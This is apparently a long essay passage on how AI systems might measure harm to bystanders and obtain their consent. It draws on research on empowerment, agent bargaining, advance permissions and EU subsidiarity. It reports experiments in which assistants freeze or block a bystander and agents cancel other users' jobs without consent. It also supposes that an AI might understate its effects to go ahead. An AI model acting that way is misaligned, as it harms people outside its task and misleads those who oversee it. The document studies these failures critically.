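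Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes them to end up below that level when an alternative would have left them better off. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), they return to the two treatments and take being cured as the default. They conclude that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, because 20% die after it and Treatment 2 would have saved four in five of them. They conclude that Treatment 2 harms 20%, because it causes every death that follows it, even when the disease would have killed the patient anyway.

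Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that the default needn't be inaction. If the default is doing one's duty, a doctor who withholds a standard treatment harms the patient, while a passer-by with no such duty only fails to help. But they give no method for choosing the default, and say that whoever applies the definition must choose it.

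The choice of baseline can decide whether someone gets a veto. Suppose a farm downstream of a proposed dam now receives 100 litres of water a minute and is legally entitled to 90. A coming drought would cut its supply to 60, but the dam would keep it at 80. The dam would leave the farm with more water than it would get without the dam, but less than it gets now or is entitled to.

| Default | Water under the default | Effect of the dam |
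|---|---|---|
| Today's supply | 100 litres | Loss of 20 |
| What would happen without the dam | 60 litres | Gain of 20 |
| Legal entitlement | 90 litres | Loss of 10 |

Inaction is hard to define for an AI that is already running something, although it seems the natural default for the affected-only rule because a refusal leaves people with whatever happens if the AI does nothing. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds. Handing control to the driver, Bob, would take ten, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. He would have suffered much worse injuries if the car had done nothing, but a car that is driving someone can't be excused for an action just because it is better than a crash. Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he could have found a way to avoid both the vehicle and the fence.

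An AI's operator would want whichever default made the AI look harmless. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to price the risks that AI agents create, addresses this by setting a safe default for each action in a contract beforehand. The default is the option that serves the same purpose while committing the agent to the least in the outside world, and the operator can't change it after seeing the price. This would stop some cheating, but bystanders would also need a say in the contract.

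Comparing an action with what would otherwise have happened also excuses people who do harm just before someone else would have. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so by this comparison Alice hasn't harmed him. If many AIs were competing, this could become a standard excuse. Each could drain a river on the grounds that another was about to. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by calculating what would have happened if Alice had left the clubs alone and Eve had still not taken them. However, they don't want to use that calculation when Alice shoots Bob painlessly to save him from being tortured to death by Eve. They show that the same causal model can describe a theft that prevents a worse theft and a shooting that prevents torture, so the model alone can't determine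 which calculation to use.

Nobody can also observe the same person's outcome both with and without an action. A trial can show how many people survive with and without a treatment, but not which survivors would have lived anyway. Researchers can therefore only work out a range for the share of patients a treatment harms, unless they make assumptions that no trial can test.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, also show that comparisons of this kind can be circular. In their invented example, at least half of tuberculosis patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But between two-thirds and five-sixths do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. If an AI compared each change only with the situation just before that change, it could make two apparent improvements and leave most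 people worse off than they were at the start.

Sawant and Stensrud would compare average outcomes, which always give a consistent ranking. But averages let one person's gain offset another's loss, which is what a veto is meant to prevent. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a harm rate, the share of people who do worse under the action that is better on average. A harm rate of 2% among 1,000 people means an action will harm about 20 of them, but applying the affected-only rule requires knowing which 20. If the AI can't find out, it has to ask all 1,000, since each is at risk.

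### Taking away people's control

To calculate harm, an AI has to know what is good for each person. It could instead try to preserve people's ability to get whatever they want, which may require knowing much less about them.

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt at this. It adds the expected future rewards of others, weighted by a "caring coefficient", to an AI agent's own reward. In one experiment, two agents in a simple grid world each have to build a box in a factory that has only one key. With the coefficient near zero, the first agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second can't finish and scores −123. With a moderate coefficient, the first agent returns the key, which lowers its own score by one point and raises the second agent's to −33.

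Consideration for one person could burden another. When the first agent cared a great deal about somebody's garden, it built a fence around the garden, which forced a third agent to take a longer route. Under the affected-only rule, the third agent would have had to agree to the fence.

In a version closer to that rule, the agent loses reward for making others worse off than they were at the start but gains none for making them better off. If several others will want to play with a doll, the agent leaves it where it is, because moving it closer to most of them would take it further from one. This protects the one who would lose out, but it also favours whoever happens to be near the doll at the start.

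Alamdari and colleagues assumed that the agent already had a realistic picture of what others might want, and didn't address how to get one. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), says an AI should pursue its goals in ways that help maximise the welfare of the whole group, and should protect other people's agency where doing so also serves that welfare. This protects individuals less than a veto would, because the group's welfare can outweigh any one member's.

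*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies bystanders directly. In one example, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the best meeting rooms. Even if the assistant doesn't know that anyone else wants them, the manager's colleagues find it harder and harder to organise their own work.

To measure such losses, they use a quantity called empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions and what the world is like a few steps later:

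Empowerment = I( actions over the next H steps ; state of the world after H steps )

Suppose someone on an open grid chooses at random among four directions. Each choice leads to a different square, so their position after one step carries two bits of information about what they chose. If boxes block two directions, so choosing either means staying put, empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If boxes block all four, it is zero.

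Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's empowerment over time, giving slightly less weight to later moments, and compare the total under two assistants:

Disempowerment = (total with a reference assistant) − (total with the trained assistant)

If the result is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. Their reference is an assistant that acts at random.

Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts of walls and boxes on a five-by-five grid, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander take the shortest available path to their goals, and when either reaches a goal, a new one appears elsewhere. The researchers divided the layouts among four types of assistant with different powers. In each layout, they trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither training objective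 included the bystander. The table shows how often the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do (100 layouts each) | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objective made little difference for the two weaker types of assistant, where the gaps could easily be due to chance, but it mattered a great deal for the stronger ones. An assistant that could stop the bystander from moving for three steps at a time disempowered the bystander in 96 of 100 layouts when it was trying to infer the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to get rid of it. The empowerment objective already models the bystander's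 movements as random, so it gives an assistant less reason to interfere. Whether more power made an assistant more dangerous to bystanders therefore depended on its objective.

The assistants also harmed the bystander in less obvious ways. One that could push boxes but not pull them moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed that corner.

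The corner case shows how much the result depends on the reference. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, so an assistant that leaves it alone counts as disempowering the bystander, even though the bystander would have lost nothing compared with having no assistant at all. The reference also affects the last row of the table, since a random assistant that can freeze people would presumably do so sometimes. That makes the 96% more striking, but it may also make the assistants that scored 27% look better than they are.

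These percentages also don't estimate how often assistants disempower people elsewhere, because the program that generates the layouts surrounds the user with boxes and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's path. Although the definition covers any change in the world, the experiments measure only freedom of movement, so they would not detect the loss of a job or a friend. The program simulates each possible first move, lets everyone act at random for two more steps, and records where the person ends up.

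Yang and colleagues also tried training an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of 110 further layouts, an assistant serving only the user disempowered the bystander. Maximising the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned significantly more reward and the user earned significantly less.

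The joint objective gives both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues accept that their method doesn't determine what the weights should be. The affected-only rule avoids choosing weights, but a bystander who refused would leave the user with no help. With several bystanders, the joint objective would also require the assistant to know what each of them can do.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) applies the idea of lost control to people who take advice from an AI, which covers some of the influence that Critch's measure misses. Its measure of lost control is what a person could have achieved alone minus what they achieve with the advice, both judged by the goals they had at the start. People can lose control in this sense while their goals stay the same, because they become less able to manage without the AI. The paper does not cover advice that changes the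 goals themselves. This would be harder to measure, because someone who changed their mind for good reasons would also do worse by their old goals.

### From a grid to a society

The table applies the three kinds of measure to some of the effects in the greenhouse case, and to a forced injection and a successful telephone fraud. The default is inaction.

| Effect | Infiltration | Counterfactual harm | Loss of control |
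|---|---|---|---|
| A sedative injected by force | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A successful telephone fraud | No | Yes | Yes, if the lost money limits what the victim can do |
| Less water downstream | Only if the river is inside someone's boundary | Yes | Yes |
| Farmers' lost sales | No | Yes | Yes, if the lost income limits what they can do |
| Religious group's distress | No | Only if distress makes a life go worse | No |

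Infiltration resembles a right over one's own body and leaves out most other losses. Counterfactual harm and loss of control cover mostly the same people as the interests test. So even an AI that calculated both measures perfectly would still need a list of rights to decide who can refuse.

In a real economy, an AI couldn't calculate its effects on other people perfectly. Yang and colleagues' assistant shares 25 squares with one bystander. By contrast, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces a single purchase order placed by an AI agent. The order changes the seller's accounts, a rival's revenue and the manufacturer's cash, and may change the risks for workers whose safety depends on the product. None of these parties helped authorise the agent to buy things. An agent that misreads a web page may also repeat the mistake many times before anyone notices, so the number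 of people affected depends on how soon somebody checks.

The calculations also get harder as the model grows. Beckers and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the time needed to decide whether an action harms someone is likely to grow exponentially with the number of variables. They expect most practical cases to be easier, because many have few variables and large ones are often repetitive.

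Small errors in identifying who is affected matter a great deal when each affected person has a veto. Suppose an AI checks a million people for an action that affects 25, and wrongly counts one in every thousand unaffected people as affected, which adds about 1,000 people. If each person has a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that everyone agrees falls from about 78% to about 0.003%. The AI could demand stronger evidence before counting someone as affected, but it would then miss more of the 25.

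These measures would therefore be more useful for deciding whom to notify than for deciding who can refuse. Notifying 1,000 people by mistake does little harm, and the people notified can point out effects the AI missed.

Some losses don't show up when an AI examines one action at a time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority and no explicit goals. Humanity can lose control of its future gradually, as people and institutions hand over one decision after another to AI, often for good reasons. Each handover might reduce a bystander's empowerment by too little to measure. An AI that compared each handover with the situation just before it would also miss the total loss, as in the tuberculosis example.

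An AI that wants to go ahead also has a reason to underestimate its effects. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that outsiders can use an AI's behaviour to put rough limits on how much harm it expects a decision to cause. This could expose an AI that expects to flood a village and reports that nobody will mind, but it wouldn't help with an AI that mistakenly believes the village is empty.

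## Asking large numbers of affected people

Even if an AI knew whom an action would affect, it might not be able to get an answer from all of them. Suppose an action affects 5,000 people, and each has a 99.9% chance of replying to a message. The chance that everyone replies is less than 1%. Replying would also take a lot of time. If AIs sent each person 1,000 requests a day, and each request took 30 seconds to read and answer, each person would spend more than eight hours a day on them.

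Instead of asking each affected person, an AI could negotiate with software that represents them, predict what they would say, or rely on permissions they gave earlier. With each of these methods, people don't decide on the particular action themselves.

### A delegate for each person

Seb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* proposes giving everyone a personal AI agent that negotiates for them. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap. Bargaining is usually expensive because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier thinks AI agents could do most of this for almost nothing.

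One of his main examples is a delivery truck that burns diesel. With invented prices, it works like this:

1. Each resident's agent learns what the resident cares about. One resident has a child with asthma, so her agent asks for €4 whenever a diesel truck enters the street. The agents of her 39 neighbours ask for 5 cents each.
2. The agents broadcast these prices, and the truck's agent sees a total of €5.95 for the street.
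3. The truck's agent compares this with the cost of going another way. If a detour costs €3, the truck takes the detour. If it costs €8, the truck's agent pays the residents and the truck drives through.

If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital quickly, her agent announces the emergency and the other agents drop their prices to clear the road.

The truck's agent doesn't have to work out whom the fumes affect, because the residents' agents come forward by naming a price. This is a new form of the self-report test and has the same weaknesses. If the fumes drift into the next street and no agent there detects them, those residents get nothing. Krier says the system would need protocols for finding all the parties to a negotiation, but he doesn't describe them.

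A resident whose agent names a price has agreed in advance to every truck that pays it. She keeps a veto only if her agent can refuse at any price. Another of Krier's examples comes closer to a veto: a developer who wants to put up an ugly building must find a price that every homeowner would accept. To discourage people from holding out for more, he suggests that homeowners form a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the least they would accept, software turns these numbers into a single offer, and everyone gets the same payment. Krier argues that members would gain nothing by overstating their minimum.

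That can't be true of every member if they must all be satisfied. Suppose 99 homeowners would accept €1,000 or more, and one would accept no less than €50,000. The lowest equal payment that satisfies everyone is €50,000 each, or €5 million in all, because of one person's minimum. A lower payment would remove that person's influence, but only by overruling them. Members might accept the risk of being overruled when they join, but anyone who stays out could still block the building. Krier also suggests that people who block a project should compensate those who lose from the refusal, but poor people could rarely afford to do so.

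Krier accepts that bargaining can't settle who starts with which rights. If residents have a right to clean air, the truck's owner has to pay them, but if trucks have a right to use the road, the residents have to pay to keep them out. The starting rights also affect the final outcome, since a poor farmer who needs cash may accept a low price for the right to pollute his land. Krier regards these rights as a collective choice, and would begin with existing law and change it through democratic politics.

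He also accepts that bargaining can't prevent some harms. Nobody can negotiate with a person who intends to release a deadly pathogen, so the state has to forbid such acts, as well as enforce the contracts that agents make. An AI that followed the affected-only rule wouldn't release the pathogen, since it would need the agreement of nearly everyone alive, but someone still has to stop people and AIs that don't follow it.

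### Bargaining among many agents

Krier's proposal assumes that a market of agents would work well. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, is more cautious. It predicts that agents will make bargaining much easier, but it also describes several ways such markets could fail. Most of these failures would matter for consent too.

If AI agents make it easy to ask large numbers of people for permission, those people could get too many requests. When AI lets applicants write customised job applications with almost no effort, employers get so many that they struggle to find the right person. Similarly, if asking 5,000 people for permission took no effort, proposers might ask for everything they could think of. One person may also run many agents that pretend to represent different people. Under the affected-only rule, a single convincing fake could block a project or demand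 payment for letting it proceed. Shahidi and colleagues discuss systems that prove each agent belongs to a unique human, including one based on iris scans. They also expect some companies to make their prices harder to compare as customers' agents get better at comparing them. Proposers could likewise obscure an action's effects as affected people's agents get better at assessing them.

It also matters who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues compare an agent that belongs to a platform to the shoes that a bowling alley lends its customers. Such an agent is convenient and works well on the platform, but it may steer people towards whatever suits its owner. If the delivery company supplied the residents' agents, their agreement would mean very little.

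Economists have begun to test how well agents bargain. Imas and Krishnan gave each language-model agent in a group one good and the goal of getting another. The agents could make deals, taking one action per round. Very small groups were able to trade, but in groups of 8 to 12, fewer than half of the transactions succeeded. Adding a central planner helped slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs didn't help much, and the agents never came to use the IOUs as money, although the models could explain in conversation why this would be sensible. When Imas and Krishnan added an exchange with money and prices, every trade succeeded.

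Part of the difficulty is the number of possible pairs. Twelve agents form 66 pairs, while 10,000 agents form nearly 50 million. A shared currency solves this problem, and Krier's residents already have one. But each trade in the experiment needed only two agents to agree, and the others couldn't block it. Success at trading therefore doesn't show that thousands of agents could all agree to the same action. Some residents may also object to an action for reasons that no payment would resolve.

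Agents may do worse when their users want to use the same thing. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used 77 scenarios in four settings to compare a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. The single agent achieved better results for the group in all four settings, even when the separate agents could message one another.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Separate Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single agent achieved 64%. As teams grew from 4 to 16 members, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. An AI that asked thousands of such agents for consent couldn't safely treat silence as agreement.

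In another setting, agents arranged shared meals and trips, and one user made a request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had nearly always received this request, but it had the message in front of it only about half to two-thirds of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a check that prevented an agent from ordering until it had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these attempts succeeded, compared with about 46% when rerun without the check. An AI seeking consent would need at least the same check, so that it doesn't act before reading a refusal.

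These results are weaker evidence against the affected-only rule than they first appear, because the best outcome for the group may not be one that everyone agreed to. In the computing experiment, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs where they did this usually scored higher. In the clinic setting, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar by moving routine appointments. Paliskara and colleagues counted a success if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one, whether or not the displaced patient had agreed to move. Under the affected-only rule, each routine patient could have refused to move.

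Instructions can also close the gap between the teams and the single agent. When the researchers told the clinic agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending a call, the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from about 71% to 95%. The single agent's success rate was 84% without these instructions.

### Whether a delegate's agreement is the person's own

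In June 2026 the organisers of a month-long temporary village in California gave its residents personal AI agents. Krier's essay was one of the inspirations, according to Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world*. The agents looked for people their users might want to meet, and negotiated with those people's agents before suggesting an introduction. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports that the agents suggested 572 introductions and that people accepted 147, about one in four. Not all the others were refusals, since some people were already overwhelmed with invitations. But if the agents' agreement had been final, people would have been committed to nearly four times as many introductions as they chose.

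In successful cases, the agents typically finished negotiating in about five seconds, while the two people took about 20 hours to say yes. People would use much of the time that delegates save to make up their minds.

The village also let AI personas divide $10,000 among 35 proposals, including a sauna and a hat made from recycled fishing nets. Residents had helped write the values their personas applied, but nobody asked them to confirm the result. One resident said their persona had voted much as they would have. Another liked theirs but corrected one of its votes. The organisers concluded that people need ways to approve, correct and withdraw decisions agents make in their name.

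People may not notice when an agent represents them badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings without checking with them first. The agents made 186 deals in the market whose results counted. In parallel test markets, some people had a weaker model as their agent. The stronger model sold the same items for $3.64 more on average, and it got $65 for a broken bicycle that the weaker model sold for $38. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically. A resident with a weak agent could accept a poor deal from a developer without realizing it was poor.

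Helping to design an agent doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in Britain helped create agents to represent them in decisions about household energy. Most came to feel that their agents represented them well. But when Fell put the same questions to the people and the agents separately, their answers matched only some of the time, and the agents' answers were more decisive and less varied. Fell warns that taking part in the design can make people trust an agent too much. At the start, all the participants wanted an agent that would advise them and act only with their explicit permission.

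If delegates are more alike than the people they represent, they will agree unanimously too often. A thousand people who each independently have a 1% chance of objecting will almost never all agree. If their delegates ran on the same model and all made the same judgement, with a 1% chance of objecting, they would all agree 99% of the time. Delegates are unlikely to be that uniform, but agents can share habits that people don't. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found that a shared traffic warning led language-model agents to respond alike, which left the group worse off.

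In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, Rothschild fairly points out that critics often compare delegates with a perfect representative, although people's own preferences are often vague and an agent may help them work out what they want. He also distinguishes helping a person choose from committing them to a deal, where mistakes do much more harm. A delegate could reasonably read thousands of proposals, reject the bad ones and negotiate better terms, while leaving the person to approve anything serious.

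### Predicting what people would agree to

Levine and colleagues recommend resource-rational contractualism, an approach that would often let an AI skip negotiation with real people or their delegates. The AI applies an existing rule when a case is familiar and the stakes are low. If the case is unusual or more is at stake, it simulates the negotiation using what it knows about each party. Bargaining among real people matters most in new situations that involve many parties and require a definite agreement.

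One way to make the choice precise is to pick the method m that maximises

expected value of [ Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N − C(m) ]

The product is the measure of mutual benefit described earlier, applied to the arrangement the method produces. C(m) measures the computing, time and trouble the method takes. Suppose the product would be 60 if the AI followed a rule, 80 if it simulated a negotiation and 90 if it asked people, and that C(m) is 1, 5 and 40 respectively. Simulation has the highest net value, at 75. If the products were ten times as large and C(m) stayed the same, asking people would have the highest net value, at 860.

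When N is large, the choice of unit can determine whether the formula makes asking worthwhile. Suppose each of 1,000 people gains $1.10. Measured in dollars, the product is about 2 followed by 41 zeros, so any cost of asking looks trivial. Measured in units worth $1.25 each, every gain is 0.88 and the product is practically zero, so no cost looks justified. A designer could avoid this by using the Nth root of the product, which is a kind of average. The larger problem would remain, because the formula gives no value to a person's agreement in itself and makes asking worthwhile only when the answers are likely to lead to a better arrangement.

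Levine and colleagues tested language models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent must decide whether to open the protected file of a research collaborator it can't reach. Half the cases were easy, because following the usual rule gave the right answer. In the others, everyone would benefit if the agent broke the rule. Models told to follow rules did poorly on these hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly everything right but produced the most text. Models told to choose between the two methods fell in between.

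However, the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, based on what they thought the parties would agree to. The experiment shows that models can reproduce the researchers' judgements, but not that they can predict what real people would say.

Even a correct prediction that someone would consent may not carry the moral weight of actual consent. Levine and colleagues suggest that in the hard cases, a property owner would agree to some damage because it benefits them, and so waives their rights. But someone who would waive a right if asked hasn't yet waived it. Ronald Dworkin made this objection to hypothetical contracts in *Taking Rights Seriously*. You can't make me sell you a painting for $100 on Wednesday just because I would have accepted that price on Monday, before I learned that the painting was valuable.

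A prediction can provide some of the same evidence as consent that an action is good for someone, but it can't replace people's power to decide what others may do to them. A veto lets someone refuse even a generous offer, whether for a foolish reason or because they dislike the person making it.

Relying on a prediction of someone's answer is easier to justify when they can't be asked, as when doctors operate on an unconscious patient. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes workshops in which people trained an AI to make medical decisions for them in case they became unable to. These people at least chose to have a proxy. Neither case justifies predicting the answers of 5,000 people who could reply if given a week.

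Prediction is also least reliable for lone objectors, the people who most need a veto. Suppose an AI detects nine in ten of those who would refuse. If five people would refuse, it will almost certainly detect at least one and stop. If only one would, it has a 10% chance of missing them and going ahead. A lone objector also probably has unusual views, which are harder to predict. Making the AI quicker to predict refusals wouldn't help much. If it wrongly expected a refusal from one in a hundred willing people, it would almost never go ahead with a proposal that affected 1,000 people.

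It would therefore be safer to use predictions to improve or drop proposals, but not to approve them. An AI that expects residents to object to a noisy night shift can remove the shift from the plan before asking anyone. Even if it then expects everyone to agree, it should still ask them.

### Permission in advance

People could also agree to whole categories of action beforehand. A resident might allow deliveries between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., require AIs to ask about anything that affects the water supply, and forbid digging close to her house. AIs would check a register of these permissions before acting. Such permission is closer to real consent than a prediction is, because the resident made a decision, though without knowing the details of each action.

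Most research on permissions for AI agents concerns the agents' users. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews and a survey in which software practitioners based their decisions on how risky an action was, how much it covered, whether they could undo it, and whether it matched what they had wanted. The paper recommends distinguishing what an agent may do from what someone asked it to do, and keeping the limits in place when its plan changes. For a resident who allows deliveries, this would mean the AI can't cut down her tree to let the truck through.

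A user's permission can't replace a bystander's. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that someone who delegates to an AI is exercising their own authority, so their limits also apply to the AI. A customer who can't permit noise in a neighbour's garden can't authorise an AI to make it either. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) asks whose consent should govern effects on bystanders who have never dealt with the agent. Under the affected-only rule, the bystanders' own consent governs, so they would need a register even if they never used AI themselves.

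People can give informed permission only if they understand what they are allowing. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, recommends telling patients in plain language that a computer system has analysed their data and that they can ask for a human to review the result. Having a health worker say this aloud in the patient's own language would be better than using a long technical form. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) suggests that consent to a personal agent should cover what it may sense, remember, infer, share, recommend and do. But more detail means more to read. People have learned to click through cookie banners without thinking, and they could easily do the same with a register that has hundreds of categories.

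People also need to be able to change their minds. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that when one agent passes work to another, the second may carry on after the user has withdrawn permission. AIs would therefore have to check the register again just before any step they couldn't reverse.

Withdrawal is harder to allow in long projects. If 5,000 people have agreed to a dam that takes a year to build, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of changing their mind during that year, there is about a 39% chance that at least one will. Few people would pay for a dam that a single withdrawal could stop. The right to withdraw would have to end at some point, perhaps when construction starts, and the AI would have to tell people the deadline before they agreed.

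Finally, an AI could announce what it plans to do and treat anyone who doesn't object as having agreed. The Party Wall Act does the opposite, treating a neighbour's silence about digging as an objection. That rule is manageable with one neighbour, but with 5,000 people somebody will almost always fail to reply and so count as objecting.

Treating silence as agreement solves this problem, but silence often reflects the default more than what people want. In 2003 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported that 12% of people in Germany, where donors had to sign up, had agreed to donate their organs. In Austria, where people were donors unless they opted out, the figure was over 99%. Germans and Austrians are unlikely to have disagreed that much about organ donation.

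An opt-out is reasonable for small effects that the AI can quickly reverse, such as a week's trial of a new delivery route, if one message can stop it. For a dam, the AI should need an explicit yes. Personal delegates could make opt-outs fairer by reading every notice and alerting people to the few that matter to them. But someone without a delegate, or whose delegate misjudged what they cared about, could still lose their chance to refuse without knowing they had it.

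## Deciding at the lowest level that can handle the matter

An AI that works out from scratch who each action affects will make mistakes, and asking all of them takes time. Societies avoid most of this work by sorting decisions into levels in advance. A household chooses its furniture, a town runs its library and a country negotiates its treaties. Subsidiarity is the principle that a decision belongs at the lowest level able to handle it well.

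In the greenhouse case, the village would decide what to build on its land, and a river authority covering the village and the 150 people downstream would decide how much water the village could take. Nobody would have to trace the effects of each new pipe. But the authority would probably decide by vote, so the people downstream would have a vote instead of a veto and could be outvoted. The authority's territory would also only roughly match where the affected people live. It might include people upstream who lose nothing, and leave out a farmer just beyond the boundary whose well depends on the river.

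More specialised bodies match the people affected by a decision more closely. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, borrows a distinction from the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks. Some systems have a few levels that each handle many subjects, such as town, region and country. Others have overlapping bodies that each handle one task. The Netherlands has both, with provinces alongside elected water boards, which manage dykes and drainage within boundaries that mostly follow the water rather than provincial borders. But a separate body for every problem would give citizens dozens of elections to follow.

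Rost summarises two justifications for subsidiarity given by the philosopher Andreas Føllesdal. The effectiveness justification is that authority belongs at the lowest level that can use it effectively. The self-government justification is that it is valuable in itself for communities to run the matters that mainly affect them, even if somebody else would run them better. The two usually support the same arrangement, because people who live in a place tend to know what it needs. They conflict when a distant body would do a better job.

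### From a papal letter to the EU treaty

Pope Pius XI gave the principle its best-known early statement in the encyclical *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), while Mussolini's government was absorbing Italy's independent associations. He wrote that it is unjust for a larger association to take over what smaller ones can do for themselves, and that it should help them instead. The principle's name, subsidiarity, comes from *subsidium*, a Latin word for help. Pius also accepted that, because conditions had changed, only large associations could now do many things that small ones used to do, so his view allows tasks to move upwards as the world changes.

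The European Union's version of this principle is in Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union. The article covers subjects on which both the Union and its member states can make law. The Union may act only if the states can't sufficiently achieve the aims of the proposed action, whether nationally, regionally or locally, and the Union can achieve them better because of the action's scale or effects. For example, if every country already teaches its children to swim well enough, the Union may not take over swimming lessons just because it would teach them better.

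However, the subsidiarity test takes the aim of the action as given. The legal scholar Gareth Davies pointed out in 2006 that this tends to favour the Union, because the test is about who can best achieve the Union's goals, not whether those goals justify the burden on the states. If the aim is for every country to have the same rule, no country can achieve it alone. In the 30 years after subsidiarity became a general principle of EU law in 1993, the EU's Court of Justice never annulled a law for breaching it.

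### How national parliaments object

The main check is therefore political. Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, national parliaments have had eight weeks to object that a draft EU law breaches subsidiarity. The period begins once the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, has sent the parliaments the draft in every official language. For a proposal dated 16 July 2025, the European Commission (2025) started the eight-week period on 4 September.

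Each of the 27 member states' parliaments has two votes, for a total of 54, and a parliament with two chambers gives one to each. Objections worth a third of the votes (18), or a quarter for proposals on police and criminal justice, trigger a "yellow card". The Commission must then review its proposal, but it may keep it unchanged if it gives reasons. Under the usual lawmaking procedure, objections worth a majority of the votes trigger an "orange card". If the Commission still keeps the proposal, a majority of votes in the European Parliament, or 55% of the member governments, can stop it on subsidiarity grounds.

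The European Parliament (2025) counted three yellow cards since 2009 and no orange cards. The first came in 2012, when twelve national parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to strike, known as Monti II. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments, not because it accepted the objections. The second came in 2013, over a plan for a European public prosecutor. The Commission kept the plan, and in 2017 twenty countries went ahead without the others. The third, in 2016, concerned pay for workers whose employers send them to another country. The Commission kept that proposal too, and it became law in 2018.

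Rost cites critics who argue that the parliaments that objected to Monti II mostly disliked the proposal itself and used subsidiarity as an excuse. People who can object on only one ground will often fit their other complaints to it. An AI's supervisors should expect the same if they let communities object only on the ground that a decision was taken at the wrong level.

Formal subsidiarity objections are also rare. The European Parliament received 34 in 2022 and 22 in 2023, across all proposals each year, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)493* (2024). National parliamentarians who work on EU affairs have asked to lower the threshold for a "yellow card", but the Commission opposes this and says it would require a treaty change, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*.

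Under this procedure, the parliaments could not veto a proposal even if they cast all 54 votes against it. Like Spain in the Lake Lanoux case, they only have a right to make someone else reconsider. After a yellow card, the body that wrote the proposal reconsiders it. If an AI proposed to take over a task from a group of towns, letting the same AI judge their objections would give the towns very little protection.

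### Two towns and their concerts

The best-known economic result on when local decisions are better is the decentralisation theorem, which the economist Wallace Oates set out in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). It applies to a service that affects only the people in the area that provides it, and that costs the same whether a local or a central government provides it. For such a service, giving each area the level that suits it best is at least as good as giving every area the same level, because no uniform level can be better for an area than its own best level.

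The theorem stops applying when there are spillovers. Suppose Easton wants 2 open-air concerts a month and Weston wants 8. Each town loses the square of the gap between the number it wants and the number it holds, and each concert also costs the other town s in lost sleep. If Easton holds a concerts and Weston holds b, their total loss is

(a − 2)² + (b − 8)² + s(a + b)

The table compares three arrangements. Neither town can hold fewer than zero concerts.

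| Cost of each concert to the other town (s) | Each town decides alone | Best uniform number | Best separate numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 32 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 43 |
| 8 | 80 | 66 | 52 |

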